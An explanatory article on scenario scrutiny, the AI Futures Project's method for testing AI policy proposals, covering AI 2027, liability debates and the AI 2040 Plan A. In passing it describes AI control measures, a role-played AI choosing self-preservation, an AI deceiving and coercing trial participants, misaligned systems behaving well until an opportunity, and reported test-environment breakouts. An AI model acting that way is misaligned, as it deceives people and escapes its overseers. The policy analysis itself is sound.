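# Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy: Testing Proposals by Writing Out What Would Happen

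## What the AI Futures Project proposed and how the test works

Scenario scrutiny is a method for testing proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The proposer tries to write a plausible, step-by-step account of a future in which the proposal makes the world better. If the account stops being plausible at some point, the proposer has found a weakness and can repair the proposal or drop it. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a nonprofit AI research foundation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, is its executive director.

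The group is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until, during 2027, they surpass humans at every task. A Chinese rival follows some months behind. The story has a "race" ending, in which humans lose control of the AI, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it one period at a time, each continuing from the last, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They insisted that they were predicting, not recommending, and later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, with their median estimates somewhat later.

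After publishing a forecast, the AI Futures Project began writing a scenario of how the US government should act, to be published with a "policy playbook" of arguments. In October 2025, while that work was under way, the group explained why it was writing a scenario. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a blog post by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that many proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can) fail when someone tries to write down a plausible future in which they help. A writer who finds where a proposal fails can then improve it.

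Turner and Kokotajlo address their challenge to anyone with a proposal for making advanced AI go well. They think the test is most useful for "grand plans", though they would also apply it to marginal policies, which aim to improve only one part of the problem. In an August 2026 interview, Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo extended the challenge to people without a plan. He said that someone who expects society to muddle through should describe what that would look like, and that it may look like *AI 2027*.

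### From proposal to scenario

The post implies an order for the steps of the test but doesn't list them. The following example is invented and simpler than any proposal Turner and Kokotajlo discuss. Suppose someone proposes requiring AI companies to tell a government office about any dangerous ability they find in their models, such as skill at designing pathogens.

The author first states the policy in enough detail that somebody could carry it out, including which companies must report, how soon, and what the office does with a report. Some proposals fail at this step because they contain little beyond an appeal to values that nobody opposes.

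Then the author writes out what would happen, starting from today's companies, laws and rivalries. Each event has to follow from the one before, so the author can't choose a happy ending and then pick whatever events lead to it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group wrote *AI 2027* this way, guessing at every point what would most likely happen next.

The writer develops the scenario by repeatedly asking "what happens next?" In the example, a company discovers that its new model can help design a pathogen, and it files a report, which the office reads. The original proposal does not say whether the office can then stop the release. If it cannot, and a competitor plans to launch a similar model within the month, the company will probably launch as well, and the report will have no effect. The proposal's author now has to either give the office the power to block releases or explain how a report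 would change anything without that power.

The next check concerns incentives. Turner and Kokotajlo suggest asking whether the world of the scenario is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others do and the constraints it faces. This is an informal version of the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing course alone. The reporting rule does badly on this check because companies that must disclose whatever they find have a reason not to look, so a scenario in which they all keep testing diligently is out of equilibrium. The author can address this by requiring the tests as well as the reports. In Turner and Kokotajlo's own example, countries that sign an international agreement on AI safety but would otherwise be racing towards AGI will probably look for ways to break out of it. The author has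 to repeat the check as the scenario moves through time, because a government that gains from an agreement in its first year may gain more from cheating in its third.

The author then asks "what if?" questions, changing an assumption to see whether the plan still works. Turner and Kokotajlo offer three examples: alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) turns out to be much harder than expected; a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator; and AGI arrives late enough for China to build its own supply of advanced chips. The author might also ask whether the reporting rule still helps if the dangerous ability appears only after release, when users have modified the model.

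The last step is to revise the policy and write the scenario again. While drafting a pause agreed between the United States and China, the group's writers noticed that much of the technology needed to check compliance did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. *AI 2027* runs to dozens of pages, but Turner and Kokotajlo regard even a one-page scenario as better than nothing.

The AI Futures Project describes a variant of the test for marginal policies. The writer sketches the future expected by default, adds the policy, and looks for a difference. If the outcome stays the same, that doesn't discredit a measure with modest aims. The writer should then find a future in which the measure does matter, and ask how likely that future is and how much the default scenario had to change to produce it.

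### Borrowing other people's incentives

The equilibrium question is hard for one person to answer, because they have to think on behalf of presidents, chief executives and foreign ministries, and someone who wants the plan to succeed is tempted to let them all cooperate. The group's tabletop exercises reduce this difficulty by assigning each actor to a different player. Turner and Kokotajlo note that the resulting scenarios are roughly in equilibrium because each participant pursues the goals of their assigned role.

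The AI researcher Steven Adler describes one such session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people sat round a conference table, playing roles that included a US president, a chief of staff and a representative of the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the group guided the play. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, in which AI grew more capable at the pace of *AI 2027* and the players decided how their characters would respond. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined its values. It was not evil, but it would choose its own preservation over what was right for humanity.

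According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the developers of Intelligence Rising, a separate game about the AI race, found that technology firms in the game generally end up racing, and that they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. The game's governments sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader when they believe they are falling behind. An author writing alone about a safety agreement could easily leave out both kinds of behaviour.

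Still, a session can expose a way of subverting a policy that its author had missed and fail to reveal others, because players only find the moves they think of. Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

### What passing and failing mean

The test is based on the idea that a good policy should improve matters in at least one plausible future, so a policy is bad if no such future exists.

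A policy with one such future is not necessarily good. It might do harm in ten other futures that are just as likely, have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, or achieve less than some alternative. Turner and Kokotajlo acknowledge this and treat a plausible scenario only as a minimum requirement for proposals.

The argument is against policies for which no plausible scenario exists, but one person's failure to write a scenario doesn't prove that none exists. That person may have known too little about chip manufacturing, or given up after an afternoon. Turner and Kokotajlo call such a failure a big red flag, which seems about right, but how much it counts depends on who tried and how hard. If several well-informed supporters of a policy all get stuck at the same point, that is much stronger evidence than one critic's failed attempt.

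The test depends mostly on the word "plausible". Without it every proposal would pass, since a writer can always invent a lucky accident. The post sets no threshold for plausibility, so scenario scrutiny is better suited to organising a dispute than to settling it. Turner and Kokotajlo treat disagreement about plausibility as part of the benefit, because it moves the discussion on to which futures are likely and which policies would suit them. A critic can point to the sentence in the story that seems incredible, and the author can defend it or change it.

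A prescriptive scenario also has to take one actor's good choices for granted, because advice would be pointless if the adviser first had to show that the government was going to follow it anyway. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group's own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, assumes that the government follows its recommendations. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise in the story by narrative fiat, while its rivals still have to behave believably. This exemption is reasonable, but it means a successful scenario shows only that the policy would work if adopted, not whether anyone will adopt it. It can also confuse readers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports that the researcher Richard Ngo found it hard to tell which parts of the plan were goals and which were there for realism.

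### Building bids and war plans

Turner and Kokotajlo defend their standard with a comparison to construction. A firm that bids for a building contract submits a blueprint, a breakdown of costs and calculations of structural integrity. These documents are not enough to win the contract, but it makes sense to require them because they let the client pick out unrealistic bids. The comparison works well for a minimum requirement but less well for the checking, because engineers broadly agree on how to calculate whether a beam will hold, and there is no such calculation for whether Beijing will honour a treaty. A building contract also has a client who can refuse incomplete bids. When a reader asked to whom people should submit their AI scenarios, Kokotajlo answered in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that proposals and their scenarios should typically be published, so that the public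 receives them. Publication lets critics look for faults, but it gives no one the power to reject a vague plan.

The other comparison, in a footnote, is with war. A general who proposes an invasion should say which army group takes which beach, when it should reach which city, and how it will meet the expected counterattack, not just "land everyone and drive for the capital." War is a closer match for AI policy than the building bid is, because other parties react in both. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo extended the comparison to the Battle of Midway in 1942. By his account, Japanese officers rehearsed their attack in war games, and in one of them the player commanding the American side had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result, arguing that the Americans did not know they were coming, but the Americans did know. Kokotajlo concludes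 that policy needs a stricter stage beyond scenario scrutiny, in which someone's job is to break the plan. The story also shows that even a good test doesn't help if planners explain away its results.

The military comparison is imperfect because a general can order army group A to the beach, but someone proposing an AI policy can't order anyone to carry it out. They have to rely on legislatures, companies and foreign governments that may have plans of their own.

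### A different exercise from scenario planning

Scenario scrutiny is easily confused with scenario planning, an older family of methods. Turner and Kokotajlo write that scenario planning is for exploring the range of possible futures and preparing for contingencies, whereas scenario scrutiny is for checking and strengthening an individual plan. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, likewise defines scenario planning as evaluating strategies across several plausible futures.

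The UK's Government Office for Science deliberately left UK government action out of the futures in its *AI Scenarios 2030*, so that officials could try different policies against the same background. In scenario scrutiny, the policy is part of the scenario from the start, and the writer follows its consequences. Officials using the GO-Science futures learn how a policy fares in each of several worlds, while an author using scenario scrutiny learns whether there is a believable route from the present to even one world in which the policy helps.

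### Irrational leaders and missing authority

Readers of the post raised two objections to the procedure itself. One commenter thought the equilibrium question was useless under Donald Trump, citing tariffs and incoherent export controls that seemed to come from ego or whim. The commenter argued that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump's AI programme on television, American policy would change enormously even though both countries' incentives would barely change.

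The post already allows for some of this in a footnote, where Turner and Kokotajlo accept that actors may miss their own best move through ignorance, failure to coordinate or lack of imagination. They ask only that the author make the reason explicit. Kokotajlo said in a reply on the AI Futures Project blog that he did not claim the real world was in equilibrium. He uses the question as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor behaves significantly against its incentives, that counts against the plan, but an author may still argue that a particular president probably will behave irrationally in the required way.

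This is a good answer for plans that depend on people being irrational in convenient ways. It helps less when a plan respects everyone's incentives but a leader wrecks it out of pique. The equilibrium question won't reveal that danger, because in equilibrium nobody acts out of pique. The author can find it with the "what if?" questions, but only if they think to ask what happens if a signatory walks out for no good reason.

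The second objection, from another commenter, was that anyone who writes a concrete scenario makes unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can override whom, and who complies without enforcement. The commenter argued that if no actor has the legitimate authority to pause, verify or enforce during a race, even a detailed scenario is fiction. They wanted scenario writers to model explicitly who can act, when, and what they would lose by doing so.

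Scenario scrutiny covers part of this. The equilibrium question should expose any assumption that actors will comply without enforcement. The definition of equilibrium also mentions the constraints that actors face, which include a lack of legal power, but nothing in the procedure prompts an author to look for it. For example, "The president orders the data centres to shut down" is an acceptable answer to "what happens next?" The order may suit the president's interests, but the president may have no legal power to give it. An author could close this gap by asking, at each decisive event, who has the authority to act and under what law.

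The same question can reveal powers that actors in a scenario leave unused. In a comment on the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader objected that the plan never considers the US government taking over the AI companies. The reader argued that the political motives are strong and that the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations supply the legal authority. If the reader is right about the law, the group's equilibrium question applies, and *AI 2040* should explain why the government does not take this tempting option.

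## Policy proposals the post puts to the test

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Turner and Kokotajlo apply the test to five proposals like those other people make, and name a different weakness in each. They call the examples "necessarily oversimplified", because a blog post has no room for better versions. An objection to a one-line proposal may not apply to a ten-page version, so each verdict holds only if it withstands the best reply a defender could give.

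### Democratic, multinational AGI

One proposal is that many countries should develop AGI together, under democratic control. Turner and Kokotajlo ask what that would look like in practice. They suspect that some advocates have little in mind beyond the idea that democracy is good. They call such a proposal an "applause light", an appeal to values that nobody opposes. They expect that its author would see how much is missing by trying to write the scenario.

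The writing would stall on choices the proposal leaves open. The project needs chips, and if most of them are American, the US government will presumably want a veto. The project's safety staff might also want to delay a training run when most member governments want to go ahead. Letting the staff stop the run would give a great deal of power to people nobody elected, but without that power the project may be no safer than a company. A scenario can't show a proposal going wrong if the proposal makes none of these choices, because it leaves open what would happen.

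Turner and Kokotajlo accept in a footnote that not every proposal for multinational development is an applause light. Their objection applies only to vague calls for such development. A defender who specifies the voting rule, the veto and what happens to private developers has answered that objection, but still faces harder ones about who would join and who would obey.

### Retraining displaced workers

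Some people think governments should respond to AGI with retraining programmes, as they did to earlier machines, because past automation generally made societies richer and displaced workers found new kinds of jobs. Turner and Kokotajlo call this a bad analogy. AGI could also do the jobs for which the workers are retraining. They imagine a world in which AI has automated all knowledge work. Office workers might move into manual trades, or into jobs where customers specifically want a human. Anyone writing this scenario then has to say whether enough of those jobs exist, how soon automated researchers will solve robotics and take over the manual work as well, and what the companies renting out AI labour have an incentive to do.

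Defenders can dispute either half of this. Turner and Kokotajlo cite a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new jobs after superintelligence will be "very people-centric", but that leaves open their question of whether there would be enough of them. On manual work, a commenter with a hardware background objected on the AI Futures Project blog that robotics will advance one physical prototype at a time, however fast language models improve. The commenter wasn't discussing retraining, but its value depends heavily on how fast robotics advances. If robots take 20 years to learn an electrician's job, a 45-year-old accountant who retrains as an electrician can work until retirement, but if they take three, the course may not have been worth the fees.

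So the post's argument is strong against relying on retraining alone to deal with AGI, but much weaker against retraining as a response to a long period in which AI does little besides office work.

### Beating China

Much AI strategy comes down to getting AGI before China does. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects to this strategy in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asking, "Then what?"

Gwern supposes that the United States builds AGI first and shows it to the world. Xi Jinping realises his mistake, declares a national emergency, and sets China on course for its own AGI within a year. During that year the Americans have millions of AGIs and must decide how to use them. They could hack the Chinese programmes on a massive scale, seek United Nations approval for air strikes on the mainland, or share the technology to placate Beijing. Or they could enjoy a year of growth above 10% until the Chinese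 systems arrive. Gwern doesn't accept the reply that the AGIs will think of something, since American leaders may be unwilling to carry out the plans that would work.

Gwern cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. Once the United States had it, the Soviet Union was bound to want one too. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking Moscow at once, which could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but such an attack was never going to happen. Turner and Kokotajlo list the slogan "win the race" under "uninterrogated consequences" because it names a goal but not what would follow from reaching it.

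Anthropic, one of the competitors, gives the fullest reply in *2028* (2026), which describes two futures. In the better one, the United States has tightened its export controls on chips and curbed distillation attacks, in which Chinese companies harvest the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. Anthropic expects democracies to use the time to set the rules for AI and strengthen their cyber defences. Allies adopt American systems, which extends the lead, and Washington gains leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. Anthropic also says that a close race would push both sides to skip safety measures, and that "race" is a misleading word because there is no finish line.

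Anthropic partly answers Gwern by explaining what the lead is for and describing one that keeps growing instead of running out after a year. But its scenario stops in 2028, which leaves open what Beijing would do once it expected never to catch up. In Gwern's scenario, Xi declares an emergency, while in Anthropic's, China spends more on its chip industry and keeps trying to smuggle chips. A permanent lead also wouldn't prevent China from eventually building a system as dangerous as the one the US had two years earlier.

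If Washington intends to use its leverage to bring Beijing to an agreement, then "winning" ends in a deal. In the discussion of *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, a LessWrong essay, its writer argues that the conditions needed to win would also support cooperation to prevent the race, which may make cooperation more likely than people think.

### An agreement that its signatories want to leave

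The purpose of an international safety agreement is clear, but not why anyone would keep to it. Turner and Kokotajlo use the label "optimistic assumptions and unfollowed incentives" for proposals that don't account for how tempted the signatories would be to break the agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the same pressure in an interview with ChinaTalk. He expects it to be rational for both the United States and China to keep advancing AI, because of its economic and military value, unless very strong evidence of danger appears.

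Defenders' best reply relies on that exception, because a government that expects to lose control of its own AI gains little by cheating. In an invented example, a government values breaking out and winning at 10, losing control of its AI at minus 100, and staying in the agreement at zero. If it puts the risk of losing control at 5%, breaking out is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so it cheats. If it puts the risk at 20%, breaking out is worth 8 − 20, or minus 12, so it stays in even if nobody is watching. With these values, cheating stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 9%.

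An agreement can therefore hold without anyone acting against their interests, but whoever writes the scenario has to include the evidence, have someone discover it in time, and give the Chinese government a reason to believe a discovery made in California.

### Legal liability

The post's most disputable example is liability, the rules that make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under current American law, a victim generally has to prove negligence, which in practice means showing that the developer skipped some well-established precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would pay however careful it had been, just as the owner of a pet tiger pays when the tiger injures a neighbour.

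Turner and Kokotajlo test this policy in the *AI 2027* scenario. OpenBrain, the leading American company, uses a system called Agent-4 internally to speed up its research 50-fold, without being sure that Agent-4 is aligned. The Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would cripple OpenBrain's research and give the lead to DeepCent and the Chinese Communist Party. Turner and Kokotajlo can't see where liability fits in. A strict liability law might have kept some risky products off the market earlier, but it doesn't resolve OpenBrain's dilemma, so they conclude that the policy doesn't address what is important.

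#### The case for suing over near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is the main published defence of tort liability for AI harms, and it draws on the economics of pollution. Weil argues that a company training a frontier model takes too many risks because it bears only a fraction of the risk it creates for everyone. Making the company pay for the harm would correct this, and the company could find the cheapest way to make its systems safer because it knows them better than any regulator does.

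Weil, like Turner and Kokotajlo, recognizes that this fails for the largest harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or ten million. He proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

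He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't recruit enough people honestly, deceives and coerces others into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million. The developer therefore pays for the risk before any catastrophe happens, while a court can still order the payment.

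Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that can neither find an insurer nor cover the risk itself could not deploy the model. According to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk in February, he still combines strict liability, insurance and punitive damages into a "central pillar" of AI governance.

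#### Back to OpenBrain

The insurance rule is the part of Weil's scheme most likely to affect Agent-4. If the law counts internal use as deployment, an insurer that can't tell whether Agent-4 is aligned will refuse to cover it, and OpenBrain will have to switch it off. But OpenBrain already had that option, and taking it still gives DeepCent the lead. With a Chinese rival two months behind, the US government would also be strongly tempted to grant an exemption.

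A narrower law might not cover Agent-4, because OpenBrain hasn't sold it to anyone. The design-defect clause of the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill whose text appears on congress.wiki, would require a claimant to show that a safer design was available when the developer sold or distributed the product.

Punitive damages have a different problem, as Weil points out. They work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages can account for a harm 1,000 times the most that anyone could insure, which would be $10 trillion if that limit were $10 billion. With ten near misses for every catastrophe, they could account for only $100 billion. Weil also notes that a misaligned system that understood its situation well might behave well until it had a chance at something more ambitious. Such a system would produce few near misses, and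 it is the kind that people who worry about Agent-4 have in mind.

Weil also doesn't claim that liability would stop a race. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's rushed system hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay for that harm. He accepts that liability starts to break down if governments nationalise AI, and that international coordination may be needed to ease race dynamics. The two sides therefore disagree less about the OpenBrain dilemma than the title of his article suggests.

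#### Where liability does better

Turner and Kokotajlo anticipate that a defender of liability who mainly fears malicious use may reject their scenario, replying that after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon, the courts would still be open and the developer could still pay. Several published proposals fit this reply. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the Legal Priorities Project, which recommended strict liability when someone uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure, and when someone misuses a stolen or openly released model. Turner and Kokotajlo do not object to people who hold this view, but they worry about those who propose liability with racing and misalignment in mind.

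A defender can also say that liability was meant to solve only part of the problem, and legislators have come to treat it that way. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that included developer liability, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that three state bills of the following year had dropped that provision. One of them became California's SB 53, which according to the California State Senate creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan revived the idea in Congress by drafting a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

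The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, goes further. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, says that companies' models already break out of test environments and hack other companies (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Those incidents look much like Weil's near misses and are some evidence that warning shots will not be rare.

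Other parts of the draft would affect OpenBrain more directly. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt. Regulators could also limit how fast capabilities grow, and Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would take effect almost immediately. None of them would bind DeepCent. Still, liability in the draft plays the supporting role that its more modest defenders claim for it, alongside powers that could stop Agent-4 directly.

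Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project advised on the drafting and tentatively endorsed the bill, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. One of Kokotajlo's reservations was that a company could accept the liability and keep its specifications secret. The exchange works only if developers face enough liability to prefer disclosure to the risk of lawsuits.

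### Pricing a marginal policy

Under the post's test for marginal policies, an author considers how likely a future is where the measure matters, and can estimate this in rough numbers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a liability law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, but only if the future differs from the default in three ways. First, a dangerous model causes an accident small enough for its developer to pay for, which has a 50% chance. Given that, there is a 40% chance that a court rules before AI has moved on. Given both, there is a 25% chance that developers respond by making their systems safer rather than by hiding incidents. The chance of all three is 5%, so the law is expected to cut the risk by 5% of 20 points, or one percentage point.

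Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be an excellent result for a law that took little political effort to pass, but a poor one if the same effort could have cut the risk by five. The author should also count the law's effect in the other 95% of futures. If it raised the risk there by half a point, perhaps by slowing down the most careful companies, that would cancel nearly half the benefit.

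Someone who worries mainly about terrorists might give the relevant future a probability of 40% and expect the same law to cut the risk there by only five points. The law would then reduce overall risk by two points, twice as much as before, although its effect within that future is only a quarter of the size. The two people could argue about the wording of the law without noticing that they disagree about which threat to worry about most.

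### Which verdicts depend on the future

The verdicts on multinational development and on beating China hold in any future because both proposals are incomplete. No discovery about AI will determine how a consortium should vote or what Washington should do with a lead. Proponents can fill these gaps only by writing more, as Anthropic did, and the new version may then fail for reasons that do depend on the future.

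The retraining and liability proposals, by contrast, are clear enough, but the post's case against them rests on the assumptions that robots follow soon after automated office work and that the main danger is a misaligned system in the middle of a race. A reader who rejects those assumptions can logically reject the verdicts.

The safety agreement falls between the two. Governments will be tempted to cheat in any future where AI is valuable, so an author who ignores that temptation has made a mistake. But whether governments give in depends on how dangerous they believe AI to be at the time.

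## The group's own plan: AI 2040

The group added a crash programme for verification to its draft of a US–China pause. Verification means the technical and physical checks that let each party see whether the other is complying. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls the programme an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. In the draft, the pause was to begin before either country had a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best humans. Because a scenario has dates, the verification equipment has to exist by the time the inspectors arrive, whereas an abstract proposal can recommend a verified pause without saying when the equipment will be ready.

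The finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's announcement doesn't use the term "scenario scrutiny", but Kokotajlo told Lawfare that scenario scrutiny was the reason for presenting the recommendations as a story. The schedule still depends on verification. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, so work has to start by about 2027 for a deal in 2029. The pause has changed since the draft. The published plan has a short halt at the start of the deal and lets AI advance again from January 2030. The long pause comes only in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts and is far more capable than the superhuman coder.

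### From the 2028 election to superintelligence

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, which doesn't stop the race. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five options, which run roughly from fastest to slowest:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence at full speed, the default |
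| C | Slows down by a few months, using up some of its lead over China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, by anything from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China for a gradual, verified scale-up |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut down frontier development |

The story doesn't reveal who wins, but the new president chooses Plan A. Plan A is basically an arms control deal, as the blog Planned Obsolescence puts it, with computer chips as the arms.

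The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Alexander considers this the easy part, because only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, and the US or China can influence nearly all of these. The factories may ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they comply. The governments then trace the chips already in use. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and the governments use sales records to find the rest. Each country moves the chips it finds to licensed sites that the other may inspect.

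Some of these data centres only run finished models for customers. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the bandwidth between chips would make such a site extremely inefficient for training new models, so inspectors wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations. Training and research happen at other sites, where companies have to publish everything they do. Outside scientists can then see how each model was made and argue about whether it is safe, instead of relying on a regulator that a company might capture. Publication also makes it harder to give a chatbot a hidden loyalty to its maker. Companies in other countries can use the published research to catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because he fears a monopoly on advanced AI.

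During the early 2030s, existing companies keep training better models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same pace. The companies stop when AI reaches the level of top human experts. The safety case at this stage rests mainly on "control", which means guarding against AIs that may not share human goals. The companies keep the AIs in guarded data centres, where other AIs watch them and people search visitors for USB drives. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment.

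Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that governments in the scenario limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. A dividend that replaces lost wages starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and, by Alexander's account, reaches $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for extreme deflation.

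Around 2040, once experts are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected leaders still make day-to-day policy, but an AI can refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. The AIs then build superintelligence.

The deal doesn't last 50 years, because the group expects it to fall apart before then. Alexander points to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and to the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, which held for a few decades and expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so the computers in a university laboratory may eventually be enough for a dangerous system, and inspectors could not find every computer that powerful.

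### The hidden 1.5%

The group estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander assumes that, in the worst case, China has hidden the rest and is using them to train a military AI. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve themselves faster and faster.

How long it needs depends heavily on how much research slows down with fewer chips. The AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If this ratio holds at every scale and the explosion would take one year with all the chips, it would take about 26 years with 1.5% of them, with a range of about 10 to 44 years. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a looser guess that ten times less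 computing power makes research three times slower, which would reduce the estimate to about seven years. This calculation is simplified, but it shows that how long the deal stays safe depends on a number the group is still unsure of.

The calculation also ignores outside help, but Plan A publishes its research, and a secret project could copy the ideas. The plan therefore tries to slow algorithmic progress and lets AI improve mainly through more computing power, since a secret project can't copy a data centre. The AI Futures Project would also like research to favour algorithms that work only at large scale, because these would help only the legal projects.

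This protection against cheating creates another danger. If the deal collapses after several years of building, both countries can race with far more chips than they had at the start. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls the extra chips "dry tinder". By Kokotajlo's ratio, 100 times the computing power makes research about ten times faster, so a leap that would have taken a year would take about five weeks. By the follow-up post's ratio, it would take about ten days.

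The plan would make the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States and China would each hold kill switches for the other's data centres. In case someone has tampered with the switches, Kokotajlo also suggests that the United States build its data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could easily seize the other's sites, so the owners would destroy their chips first. He hopes this would make missile strikes, which might start a world war, unnecessary.

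The scenario includes a branch in which China tries a covert project anyway. According to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project blog, the project has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, so it "would not be worth taking in the first place". That conclusion doesn't follow from the probability alone, because a 9% chance would be worth taking if the benefit of winning were more than about ten times the harm of getting caught.

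The same reader objects that China might sign the deal and cheat because it benefits from slowing America down. China would get that slowdown even if it kept to the deal, so this is a better reason to sign than to cheat. But it does mean China would lose less if it were caught. After five years of open research, China would know most of what American companies know, and blowing up the new data centres wouldn't restore the American lead. If China can leave the deal in a stronger position than it entered, the threat of ending the deal won't deter it much. The reader suggests a blunter description of Plan A, in which America gives up part of its lead for several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave. That seems fair, although the group wants other countries to catch up and would not see all of the lost lead as a drawback.

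### Wise America, self-interested China

In applying its own equilibrium question to the plan, the AI Futures Project worked hardest on China's side. Alexander gives Beijing two motives for signing: it shares the fear that AI is moving too fast, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Some critics think a tie is unachievable, and Mowshowitz reports their argument that China will refuse any deal that keeps it behind while America will insist on staying ahead, leaving no terms both could accept. He concedes that finding such terms will at best be difficult, but replies that many agreements looked impossible until there was enough pressure to make them. The AI Futures Project itself treats the question as open and asks for more research on how the Chinese Communist Party would respond.

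Other countries have incentives too. Mowshowitz includes a reaction from Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the main reason for choosing Canada is that the United States could easily seize them. Mowshowitz doesn't think this part of the problem is especially hard if the economics work.

America is different because the scenario simply stipulates that it is wise. That is reasonable for the decision in 2029, but Plan A requires the wisdom to last for a decade. Voters choose a president again in 2032 and 2036, and either winner could cancel the deal. The AI Futures Project expects tens of trillions of dollars' worth of pressure from industry against regulation. "America is wise" is not the kind of explicit reason that Turner and Kokotajlo ask for when an actor ignores its incentives. The scenario does give such a reason for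 the later years, when trustworthy AI forecasters show voters and politicians where each policy leads. Alexander calls this the scenario's "excuse" for the political will it needs. Plan A therefore makes a serious attempt to meet the equilibrium standard for other countries but mostly exempts the United States from it.

The authors don't expect America to act this wisely, and put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo's interviewer at Lawfare noted that by August he had raised his own estimate from 15% to 18%, after a July incident in which an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment. He had also lowered his estimate of the chance of an all-out race from 30% to 20%.

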